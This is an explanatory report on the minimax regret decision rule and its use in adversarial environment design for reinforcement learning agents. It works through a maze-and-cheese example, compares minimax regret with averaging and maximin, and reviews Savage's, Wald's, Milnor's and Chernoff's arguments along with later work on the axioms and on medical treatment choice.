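# Minimax regret and adversarial environment design for reinforcement learning agents

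## What is the agent trained on, and what is regret?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing when nobody knows how likely the possible circumstances are. It judges each option by the circumstance in which that option falls furthest short of the best result available there, and recommends the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) adapted it to train artificial agents in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their scheme, a second program, the adversary, builds environments in which the agent does badly compared with what was possible, and the agent trains on those. They call the general approach, in which software picks training environments to suit the agent's current abilities, unsupervised environment design (UED).

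### A mouse in a maze

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. Most of what follows uses one example, a maze of 13 by 13 squares from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse starts on one square, a piece of cheese lies on another, and walls fill some of the rest. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays put if a wall or the edge is in the way. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward, and the episode ends after 128 steps if the mouse hasn't reached the cheese.

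The agent's **policy** is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. This mouse observes the whole maze as a stack of three grids, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese. A neural network turns these grids into a probability for each of the four moves, so the same policy can take different routes through the same maze on different tries.

The **return** is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues set to 0.999. The maze holds only one reward, so a mouse that reaches the cheese on its d-th move gets a return of γ^(d−1). Reaching it in ten moves gives 0.991, reaching it in a hundred gives 0.906, and never reaching it gives 0. Apart from the cut-off at 128 steps, discounting is the only reason a short route is better than a long one. The policy's choices and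 the environment can both involve chance, so the quantity that matters is the expected return, the average over many tries. It is usually written V(π; θ), where π is the policy and θ is the maze.

### One simulator, many levels

A **level** is one fully specified environment, in which the walls, the mouse's start and the cheese's position are all fixed. With those left open, the simulator represents a family of environments. The mouse and the cheese occupy two different squares, and each of the other 167 squares either has a wall or doesn't, which makes about 5 × 10^54 levels. Many of them are useless because the mouse or the cheese is walled in.

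Any training run will visit only a small fraction of these levels. Training on just a handful doesn't work, because the agent overfits to those levels and does much worse on new ones. According to *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post from a research group that works on the problem, closing that gap takes more than 10,000 training levels even in simple grid worlds or Atari-like games.

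Somebody has to decide how often each kind of level appears in training. These probabilities are called the **level distribution**. Deployment has its own level distribution, which may be quite different. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer can easily name the free parameters, which are the positions of the objects, but may have no idea which arrangements are typical. Even a developer who knew every awkward case would need a lot of time to write down sensible probabilities for all of them.

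The mouse's trainers faced a smaller version of this choice and deliberately favored some levels over others. They wrote one level generator that always puts the cheese in the top-left corner and another that puts it on a random free square. Both generators give each square a 25% chance of being a wall. Mixing the two in different proportions produces a series of level distributions in which cheese away from the corner ranges from common to very rare.

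### Domain randomization and the average

The ordinary way to train on such a family is **domain randomization**, which repeatedly draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent on them. The hope is that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world will look like one more variation. The method's best-known early success was in computer vision. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in a cluttered scene.

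In robot control, engineers usually build a simulator close to the real machine and calibrate it, then randomize it so that the range of simulated conditions covers the real one. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the next step as finding a policy with a high average value across the simulated environments. This **average-return objective** maximizes V(π; Λ), the expected return of a policy π when levels are drawn from a distribution Λ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it maximum expected value.

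An average weights each level by its frequency, so failures on rare levels barely lower it. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese lies away from the corner in one maze out of 10,000. A mouse that is perfect in the corner mazes but fails in the others loses at most 0.0001 of average return. A mouse that reaches the cheese in every maze but always takes one step more than it needs loses about 0.001, ten times as much. Removing the extra step from every route therefore raises average return more than learning to solve the rare mazes.

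The mouse also rarely sees an off-corner maze during training. It trains on batches of 256 mazes, so at a rate of one in 10,000, an off-corner maze turns up about once every 39 batches, and its effect on the policy can be outweighed by that of the other 255 mazes in the batch. A full run of 200 million steps includes roughly 160 off-corner mazes out of 1.6 million.

A perfect optimizer would still get the rare mazes right, because they affect the score. Real training is imperfect, and a policy that ignores those mazes already gets very close to the best possible score. The mouse may therefore learn to run to the corner whether or not the cheese is there, which is an example of goal misgeneralization.

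Agents also perform worse in configurations they rarely see in training. Dennis and colleagues point out that good average performance does not guarantee good performance in a specific, difficult configuration. Randomly scattered blocks almost never form long corridors, and when they tested domain-randomized agents on two hand-designed mazes, the agents never solved either one.

A developer who knows which rare levels matter can simply include more of them in training. The problem is harder if nobody has noticed these levels, because training then needs some signal that identifies them.

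### Regret in a level

Low return is the obvious candidate for that signal, and it is a poor one. A mouse gets a return of 0 when it ignores cheese three squares away. It also gets 0 when a wall seals off the cheese completely, and practice in that second maze teaches it nothing. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what was achievable. The **regret** of a policy in a level is the best expected return that any policy could achieve there, minus the expected return of the policy in question:

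regret(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

If the shortest path to the cheese takes 10 moves, the best achievable return is 0.999^9, or 0.991. A mouse that wanders and arrives on move 50 gets 0.999^49, or 0.952, so its regret is 0.039. A mouse that sits in the corner until time runs out has a regret of 0.991. For a mouse that takes the shortest path half the time and sits in the corner the other half, the expected return and the regret are both about 0.496. If a wall seals off the cheese, the best achievable return is 0, so every policy has zero regret.

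Regret is never negative, because the policy being tested is one of the candidates for the maximum. It is zero exactly when no policy could do better in that level. A shortest-path algorithm computes the first term of the formula in the maze, but that term is unknown in most simulators worth training in, so practical methods have to estimate it.

The benchmark in the formula, the best achievable return, depends on the level but not on the policy under test. For a fixed level distribution, its average is therefore a constant, and the policy with the lowest average regret is also the one with the highest average return. Regret only makes a difference when something chooses the levels in response to the policy. Under the minimax regret objective, a policy's score is its highest regret on any level, however rarely a developer would have drawn that level. The mouse that ignores cheese outside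 the corner loses only 0.0001 on average under the fixed distribution, but nearly 1 under minimax regret.

### The other regret

Regret has a more common meaning in machine learning, which is easy to confuse with this one. It comes from the theory of bandits, named after the "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the standard setting, in which a gambler faces a row of machines, plays one per round and sees only what that machine pays. After n rounds, the gambler's regret is the total that the single best machine would have paid over those rounds, minus the total that the gambler collected. If the best machine would have paid 60 coins over 100 rounds and the gambler collected 48, the regret is 12.

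The gambler's regret is a running total that includes every coin lost while finding out which machine was good. Regret in a level depends on the agent's current policy, not on how the agent learned it. A mouse that made mistakes for a million episodes but now walks straight to the cheese has zero regret.

The benchmarks differ too. The gambler's regret is measured against playing one machine throughout, and a gambler who switches cleverly can beat that. If two machines pay out in alternate rounds, perfect switching collects twice as much as either machine alone, so the regret is negative. The mouse's regret is measured against the best possible policy, which may react to every turn of the maze.

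The bandit definition is still common. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) measures a learner against the best fixed arm, with losses in place of payouts. "Minimax-optimal" in its title refers to a bound on that cumulative shortfall, so a search for "minimax regret" will turn up many papers on a different quantity from the one in this report.

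The two are still related, because Dennis and colleagues trace the bandit literature back to Savage's rule, and bandit theory also includes an adversary. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payouts, possibly after watching how the gambler plays. If the owner set every payout to zero, the gambler would have no regret, just as the mouse has none when the cheese is sealed off.

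### The agent and the adversary as a game

Under minimax regret, the agent picks a policy and the adversary picks levels. The adversary's score is the regret and the agent's score is minus the regret, so this is a two-player **zero-sum game**, where any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

A smaller game than the full maze shows how such contests settle. Suppose the mouse stands at a fork, cannot see the cheese, and has time to try only one branch. Cheese at the end of the left branch would bring a return of 0.9. The right branch is longer, and cheese there would bring 0.6 (the discounting is heavier than before). The regrets are then:

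| | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes left | 0 | 0.6 |
| Mouse goes right | 0.9 | 0 |

If the mouse and the adversary must each make one definite choice, the mouse's regret depends on who chooses first. When the mouse chooses first, the adversary puts the cheese in the other branch, so the mouse does best by going left, which gives it a regret of 0.6. When the adversary chooses first, the mouse goes to the cheese and has zero regret.

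Both sides can also randomize by using a **mixed strategy**, which is a set of probabilities over the available choices. If the mouse goes left 60% of the time, its expected regret is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 with the cheese on the left and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the cheese on the right, so the adversary gains nothing by preferring one side. If the adversary puts the cheese on the left 40% of the time, the mouse's expected regret is 0.36 whichever way it goes. These two strategies form a **Nash equilibrium**, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

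With mixed strategies, it also no longer matters who commits first. The mouse can keep its expected regret to 0.36 even if it announces its probabilities in advance, and the adversary can force 0.36 even if it announces its own. John von Neumann proved the general result, the **minimax theorem**, in 1928. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side, if mixed strategies are allowed, the lowest worst-case expected loss that one player can guarantee equals the highest expected payoff that the other can force.

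In the full game, the adversary's mixed strategy is a distribution over levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume finitely many levels, states and actions, which gives the game the same value whichever player moves first. For a mouse that sees the whole maze, that value is zero, because a single policy can find and follow the shortest path in every level. In games with infinitely many choices, the value can differ depending on who moves first.

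The agent's policy at an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the adversary can improve, is a minimax regret policy. One can therefore look for such a policy by training the two against each other. The theorem does not show that two neural networks will reach an equilibrium in training, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

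## How does minimax regret choose differently from maximin and from averaging?

Minimax regret is one rule for what decision theorists call "decision under ignorance", a choice without known probabilities. Two other rules are to treat all circumstances as equally likely and to compare options only by their worst results. Dennis and colleagues trace the equal-probability rule to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the worst-case rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, and minimax regret to Savage. They also show that, under mild assumptions, choosing such a rule is the same problem as choosing how to generate training levels.

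Suppose the mouse's developer can choose between three policies. The explorer searches the maze methodically, the runner dashes ahead and rarely turns back, and the idle policy never moves. There are also three kinds of maze: A is open, B is intricate, and in C a wall seals off the cheese. The policies earn these returns (with heavier discounting than before):

| | A: open | B: intricate | C: no path |
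|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Runner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This example allows only these three policies. A mouse that could tell the mazes apart could run in A and explore in B. It would then have zero regret in every maze, so there would be no trade-off.

### Equal probabilities

Laplace's **principle of insufficient reason** gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another. The developer then picks the policy with the highest average. With a weight of one third on each kind of maze, the explorer averages 0.43, the runner 0.33 and the idle policy 0, so the developer picks the explorer.

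The result of averaging depends on whether each kind of maze or each individual maze counts as one possibility. A, B and C are kinds of maze, and each includes many individual mazes. Randomly scattered walls seldom form long corridors, so suppose that eight mazes in ten are open, one is intricate and one has no path. Giving every individual maze the same probability puts weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the three kinds. The runner then averages 0.73 and the explorer 0.62, so averaging chooses the runner. Domain randomization with a uniform distribution over mazes weights the kinds in this way.

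Compared with the explorer, the runner gains 0.2 in A and loses 0.5 in B, so its average is higher whenever A is more than two and a half times as likely as B. If the developer knows that A will be that common in deployment, choosing the runner is reasonable, because it will collect more reward over many episodes. But Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, pointed out that in many statistical problems one can't assume that such a probability distribution exists, and that where it does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

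### The worst result

Wald's rule for those cases was to minimize the maximum risk, defined as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of gathering data. Applied to returns, where higher is better, the same idea becomes **maximin return**, which chooses the policy whose lowest expected return is highest. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a web page on the method, Wald adapted it from von Neumann's game theory by casting Nature as the opponent. A cautious decision maker assumes that Nature will pick the worst circumstance for them.

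Every policy in the table gets 0 in maze C. The explorer, the runner and a mouse that never moves therefore all have a lowest return of 0, and maximin ranks them equally. An adversary that tries to minimize the mouse's return can pick C every time, and the mouse then learns nothing.

### The largest shortfall

The best achievable returns in the three mazes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Subtracting each policy's return from these gives the regrets:

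| | A: open | B: intricate | C: no path | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Runner | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Idle | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

Minimax regret picks the explorer. Maze C no longer affects the choice, since no agent can do better than 0 there. An adversary that maximizes regret would send the explorer to A and the runner to B, where each has something to learn, and would have no reason to send either to C.

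Worst-case regret and worst-case return rank policies differently only because the best achievable return varies from maze to maze. If the best achievable return were 0.9 in every maze, regret would always be 0.9 minus the return, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret would also have the highest worst-case return.

### Savage's objection to Wald's rule

Savage set out the regret version in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains his objection to the return version with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is defective. The worst result is −1 for replacing it and −10 for using it, so the maximin choice is to replace it.

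That may be sensible, but suppose the owner can first test the ladder for free, with a test that is wrong 5% of the time. An owner who follows the test gets −1.45 on average if the ladder is defective, because the test occasionally passes a defective ladder, and 0.90 if it is sound. Buying a new ladder regardless of the result still guarantees −1, so under maximin the owner throws the old ladder away even when it passes the test, which Savage thought absurd. He stated this objection without exceptions, but an infallible test would produce a tie, since an owner who followed it would also never do worse than −1.

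Under minimax regret, the owner follows the test instead. If the ladder is defective, the best possible result is −1, and following the test has a regret of 0.45. If the ladder is sound, following the test has a regret of 0.10, while throwing the ladder away has a regret of 2. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.45 for following the test and 2 for always buying.

Savage also discussed an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, in which someone watches a possibly biased coin land n times and then has to predict the next toss. The prediction is a number q between 0 and 1, and the fine is (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. If the true probability of heads is p, the expected fine is

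(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the prediction and is largest for a fair coin, where it equals 0.25. Always predicting one half gives an expected loss of 0.25 for every coin, whereas any prediction that depends on the tosses has a slightly higher expected loss if the coin is fair. Maximin therefore chooses one half even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret includes only the first term, the squared error, so minimax regret uses the tosses. After 100 tosses, its prediction has an expected regret of about 0.002 for every coin, while always predicting one half has a regret of 0.25 for a coin that always lands heads.

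Minimax regret may not avoid the problem entirely. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) cites a 1992 argument by Parmigiani that minimax regret can also lead people to ignore extensive information.

### Did Savage endorse minimax regret?

Savage at first believed the regret version was Wald's. Wald defined the loss from a correct decision as zero. If the best decision always has zero loss, the loss from any other decision is also its regret, so the loss and regret versions coincide in the problems Wald considered typical. But Wald explicitly disavowed the regret version. In conversation, he called it Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage claimed little or no originality for it. He disliked the word "regret", which he found emotionally charged, so in his book "loss" means what people now call regret.

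Savage thought regret gave a much better version of the minimax rule, but he did not think the rule was right in general. One of his counterexamples was an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same worst regret, so the minimax regret choice is to toss a coin. Savage expected his readers to see betting against obsolescence as a very sound investment.

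He was more favorable to the rule when the worst regret it guaranteed was small compared with what the alternatives could lose. He thought cheap observations often made that regret small. He also proposed the rule as a compromise for a group whose members want the same thing but disagree about probabilities. The group would choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected shortfall, as judged by any member. Even so, he called minimax at best a rule of thumb, and in a preface dated 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he held that people should use their own personal probabilities. Later work on the rule's axioms and paradoxes raised further objections.

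### Choosing at random

The developer can reduce the mouse's worst regret further by having it choose between the two policies at random at the start of each episode. If it runs with probability q and explores otherwise, its expected regret is 0.2(1 − q) in A and 0.5q in B. Running more often lowers the regret in A and raises it in B, so the worst regret is lowest when the two are equal. This happens at q = 2/7, where both are 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with a worst regret of 0.2 for always exploring.

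The adversary can force a regret of 1/7 by picking A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. The explorer's expected regret is then 5/7 × 0.2 = 1/7, the runner's is 2/7 × 0.5 = 1/7, and the idle policy's is 0.81. No mixture of the three has an expected regret below 1/7, so the adversary's probabilities and the mouse's form a Nash equilibrium.

At those probabilities, A is two and a half times as likely as B, the ratio at which the runner and the explorer have the same average return. More generally, Wald showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution also minimizes average loss for some distribution over circumstances, which he called least favorable. So when random choice is allowed, minimax regret is a kind of averaging in which the adversary sets the weights. The weights alone don't determine the mouse's policy, because every mixture of running and exploring has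 the same average return under them. Only running with probability 2/7 also keeps the regret down to 1/7 in both mazes.

### A guarantee of success

Dennis and colleagues justify minimax regret with a theorem about tasks that have a clear line between success and failure. It has three conditions:

1. Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and F_max is below S_min.
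2. The gap between the two ranges, S_min − F_max, is larger than the width of the success range and larger than the width of the failure range.
3. Some single policy succeeds in every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares regrets with the gap between the lowest success score, S_min, and the highest failure score, F_max. If a policy succeeds in every solvable level, its regret in those levels is at most the width of the success range. In unsolvable levels every policy fails, so its regret is at most the width of the failure range. Both widths are smaller than the gap. If a policy fails in a solvable level, it scores F_max or less where another policy could have scored S_min or more. Its regret is then at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

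The three policies in the table meet the conditions if returns of 0.6 or more count as successes and returns of 0.1 or less as failures. The success range is then 0.3 wide, the failure range is 0.1 wide, and the gap between them is 0.5. The explorer succeeds in both solvable mazes, so minimax regret picks it. Averaging with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 picked the runner, even though it fails in B. Maximin would accept the idle policy, which fails in every maze.

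Better weights would have fixed averaging in that case, but sometimes no weights work. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels, in which a steady policy earns 75 in every level. Five riskier policies each earn 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. Whatever the weights, at least one risky policy averages 80 or more, so averaging never picks the steady policy. Minimax regret picks the steady policy because its worst regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

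The guarantee fails if successes differ too much. Suppose the explorer is slower and earns only 0.3 in the open maze, which the developer still counts as a success. Successes now range from 0.3 to 0.9, a width of 0.6, and the gap has shrunk to 0.2. The explorer's worst regret is now 0.6 and the runner's is still 0.5, so minimax regret picks the runner even though it fails in the intricate maze.

The returns at the fork in the earlier example fit the first two conditions, since success brings 0.6 or 0.9 and failure brings 0. But the mouse has time for only one branch and can't see the cheese, so no single policy succeeds in both levels. Neither minimax regret nor any other rule can guarantee success there.

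The theorem's conclusion can also fail when the agent chooses at random. The mixture of running and exploring has an expected return of 0.46 in the intricate maze, which is neither a success nor a failure, so it violates the first condition. Its worst regret is lower than the explorer's, but it fails in two out of seven visits to that maze. Similarly, in the five levels, picking one of the risky policies at random gives a regret of 20 everywhere, lower than the steady policy's 25, but fails one time in five. This matters for reinforcement learning because neural network policies usually choose their actions at random.

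A weaker guarantee still holds, because each failure in a solvable level adds regret of at least the gap. The probability of failing there is therefore at most the policy's worst regret divided by the gap. In the table, that limit is 1/7 divided by 0.5, which is the 2/7 found above. If all successes give the same return and all failures give the same return, a policy that always succeeds where it can has zero regret. Random failures would then only raise the regret, so the original guarantee holds in full.

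### When maximin is the better choice

Minimax regret will accept a worse result in one level to avoid a large shortfall in another. If the developer removes maze C from the table, maximin picks the explorer, which earns at least 0.6 in both remaining mazes. The minimax regret mixture raises the expected return in the open maze from 0.7 to 0.76 but lowers it in the intricate maze from 0.6 to 0.46, where the mouse gets only 0.1 when it runs. If any return below 0.5 meant a wrecked robot, the developer would do better with maximin.

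The difference is starker when one option can cause serious harm. Suppose a delivery drone can fly or stay put. In calm weather, flying earns a reward of 10 and staying earns 0. In a storm, flying earns −5 because the drone crashes, and staying earns −1 because the parcel is late. Flying has a worst regret of 4, from the storm, and staying has a worst regret of 10, from the missed delivery in calm weather. Minimax regret therefore chooses flying, while maximin chooses staying, which people who could be hurt in a crash would presumably prefer.

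A defender of regret could reply that −5 was too mild a penalty for a crash. At −20, flying has a worst regret of 19, and minimax regret also keeps the drone on the ground if it must make one definite choice. If the drone may choose at random, it still flies about a third of the time. Minimax regret depends on how large the returns are, because it subtracts one from another. Maximin, without random choice, needs only a ranking of the outcomes. This is an advantage when the developer is sure that a crash is the worst outcome but can't say how many late parcels it equals.

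Maximin also suits contests in which a real opponent gains whatever the agent loses. Such an opponent tries to lower the agent's return, regardless of how well another policy would have done. Dennis and colleagues note that control engineers and robust reinforcement learning researchers have long trained against worst cases of this kind.

Maximin has a practical advantage, because the trainer only has to measure the agent's own return and doesn't need to know the best return achievable. However, training can fill up with unsolvable levels unless the trainer can filter them out.

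## Is minimax regret a reasonable rule for decisions under ignorance?

Examples like the ladder and the drone test a rule one case at a time. A more systematic test is to write down general conditions, or axioms, that a sensible rule should meet and check which rules meet them. *Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, is an early study that does this. The version published in 1954 compares four rules on ten axioms: equal-weight averaging, maximin, minimax regret, and a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results.

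With policies as the options and levels as the circumstances, the comparison comes out like this:

| Axiom | What it requires | Averaging | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all policies, without cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | Relabeling policies or levels changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination | A policy with a higher return in every level ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
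| Continuity | A ranking that holds arbitrarily close to a problem does not reverse at the problem itself | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | Changing the unit or zero point of all returns together changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a policy does not change the ranking of the others | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| Column linearity | Adding the same amount to every policy's return in one level changes nothing | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
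| Column duplication | Adding a copy of a level changes nothing | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity | Tossing a coin between two equally ranked policies is no worse than either | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Special row adjunction | Adding a policy that an existing one matches or beats in every level changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A two-policy example shows how averaging and maximin can fail. Policy X earns 0.5 in both of two levels, and policy Y earns 0.7 in level 1 and 0.2 in level 2. Averaging selects X, by 0.5 to 0.45, but if the simulator contains a second copy of level 1, Y's average rises to 0.53 and averaging selects Y. Maximin also selects X at first, but it switches to Y if every policy gets a bonus of 0.4 in level 2, even though the mouse gets the bonus whatever it does. Minimax regret selects X throughout, because neither change affects the worst regrets of 0.2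 for X and 0.3 for Y.

### Why every rule fails somewhere

No rule can satisfy all ten axioms. Four policies and three levels show why:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 4 |

P earns more than Q in every level, so P ranks higher. Swapping levels 2 and 3 turns Q into R, so by symmetry they tie. R and S also tie, because subtracting 2 from both in level 3 leaves (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and swapping levels 1 and 3 turns one into the other. P therefore ranks above S.

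In a direct comparison of P and S, levels 1 and 2 are copies of each other, so one can be dropped. That leaves (3, 1) against (0, 4). Subtracting 1 from both in the last level gives (3, 0) against (0, 3), which is a tie. P can't both tie with S and rank above it.

Each rule blocks the argument at a different step. Averaging does not permit dropping the copied level, and maximin does not permit subtracting the same amount from both policies' returns. Under minimax regret, every paired comparison holds, but the comparisons cannot be chained together because each assumes a menu of only two policies. Keeping both column axioms, along with ordering, symmetry and strong domination, requires letting the ranking depend on the menu.

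### Chernoff's objection

The statistician Herman Chernoff thought that this was too much to give up. Suppose a third policy, Z, becomes available, which earns 1.0 in level 1 and nothing in level 2:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Worst regret without Z | Worst regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Z | 1.0 | 0.0 | | 0.5 |

Z raises the best achievable return in level 1 from 0.7 to 1.0, which adds 0.3 to the regret of both X and Y there. X already had its worst regret in level 1, so its worst regret rises to 0.5. Y previously had no regret in level 1, so its worst regret stays at 0.3. The rule therefore switches from X to Y, even though it doesn't choose Z and the returns of X and Y haven't changed. Even more strangely, Y loses to both X and Z in pairwise comparisons. Against Z alone, Y has a worst regret of 0.3 and Z has 0.2.

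Savage compared this to a customer who sees that the butcher has geese and therefore takes a duck instead of a chicken or a ham.

A new option can be a good reason to change one's mind about the old ones when it provides relevant information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant might order salmon, then switch to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails, because serving snails suggests a capable cook. But adding Z provides no information about which level the mouse is in.

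Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker axiom, used in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006), under which a new option can change the ranking of the existing options only if it is the single best option in some circumstance. If Z earned 0.7 in level 1, it would only match Y there, and X would remain the choice.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Y is a little better and earns 0.8 and 0.3. If only X and Y are available, playing X 40% of the time gives the lowest worst-case regret. If Z is also available, always playing Y does, so Z again changes the choice even though it is never played.

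An obvious repair is to compare policies only in pairs, so that third options can't affect the result, but this can produce cycles. Suppose three policies earn (1, 0.4, 0), (0, 1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 1) on three levels. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each time with a worst regret of 0.6 against 1. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, tried a different repair. He listed eight properties that no common rule has all of, and proved that an iterated version of minimax regret has all eight under certain conditions on the problem. He also gave examples showing that the conditions can't be dropped.

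### Replies to Chernoff

Savage conceded that it would be absurd to say that minimax regret selects the best option, but he knew of nobody who said so. He said people used it as a rule of thumb when they had no workable notion of "best", either because they rejected personal probabilities or because their own were too vague. He added that a ranking that never depends on the menu has a drawback too. If it also respects his **sure-thing principle**, it practically defines a set of personal probabilities, which the decision maker was supposed to lack. The principle implies that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on circumstances in which both give the same result.

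Maximin's ranking of existing options doesn't change when new options are added, but maximin violates the sure-thing principle. Its preference for X over Y disappears once the simulator includes a maze with sealed-off cheese, because X and Y then have the same worst case.

Savage also thought menu dependence was natural for a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck, even if no member is confused.

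Later economists built menu dependence into their theories. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) gives axioms for a person who anticipates regret but may also have views about what is likely. One special case of his model generalizes Savage's rule by using a set of probability distributions. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) treats failures of row adjunction, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity. In the example above, someone with definite probabilities for the two levels would rank X and Y by their averages, which Z could not affect. These theories show that menu dependence can come from a coherent set of preferences, but axioms can't establish whether anyone ought to have those preferences.

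Research on choosing medical treatments also offers a practical case for the rule. Manski's *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* considers a planner who treats a new group of patients in each period, using either a standard treatment with known results or a new one whose results are initially unknown. Suppose the standard treatment cures 60% of patients and the new one might cure anywhere from none to all. If a fraction f of the patients get the new treatment, the regret is 0.4(1 − f) if the new treatment always works and 0.6f if it never does. These are equal when f is 0.4, so minimax regret gives the new treatment to 40% of the patients. If early results narrow its possible cure rate to between 50% and 90%, that share rises to 75%.

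Maximin would give the new treatment to nobody in either case, because it might be worse than the standard one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that maximin similarly keeps the existing treatment, whatever the data show, in problems where the data cannot fully settle how well a treatment works. Manski has continued to use the largest regret as a standard, including in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2022) to judge medical decisions that treat estimated probabilities of illness as if they were exact. Chernoff's objection matters little in the two-treatment problem as long as the available treatments stay the same.

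### What is on the menu for a neural network?

For a trained agent, the natural menu is the set of policies its network can represent. None of this decision theory was written with neural networks in mind, so what follows is inference from the definitions.

Suppose a developer switches to a larger network, which can represent a new policy that does unusually well in one kind of level and badly elsewhere. Like Z, this policy raises the benchmark in that kind of level, which may change the minimax regret choice among the old policies even if nobody would ever deploy the new one.

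This can only happen if the smaller network left room for improvement in some level. The benchmark is computed separately for each level, so one specialist policy per level is enough to raise it to the ceiling. In the mouse's maze, such a specialist only has to follow one route. A developer can also compute the ceiling without the network, using a shortest-path algorithm. Once the benchmark is fixed at the ceiling in every level, adding policies no longer affects the ranking. With ceilings of 1.0 and 0.5 in the example, Y beats X whether or not Z is available.

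So I would not expect Chernoff's objection to matter much in simulators where the best return is known.

It matters more for methods that use a second trained agent's performance as the benchmark, because that agent's abilities determine what counts as a shortfall.

### Comparing returns across levels

Minimax regret subtracts returns within each level and then compares these differences across levels. This comparison assumes that a regret of 0.3 is equally bad in every level. If the designer doubles all rewards in level 1, X earns 1.0 there and Y earns 1.4. X's worst regret is now 0.4 and Y's is still 0.3, so the choice switches from X to Y, although both policies behave as before.

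The other rules have the same weakness. Doubling the rewards in level 1 makes averaging switch to Y as well, and cutting them to a quarter makes maximin switch. Minimax regret's choice is guaranteed to stay the same only when we add a constant to all the rewards in one level or rescale every level by the same factor.

Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret still needs some comparability of payoffs across levels, though one might expect it to need less than maximin does because it is based on differences within a level. Their result requires the best outcome in any circumstance to be strictly better than the worst outcome in any other. When payoff ranges overlap in this way, minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies their version of Milnor's axioms. Without the overlap, other rules may satisfy the axioms too. For example, if every payoff in a boom is higher than every payoff in a recession,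 a rule that ignores all the booms or all the recessions can satisfy them. The payoff ranges of mazes with reachable cheese overlap, since the mouse can fail in any of them and earn 0.

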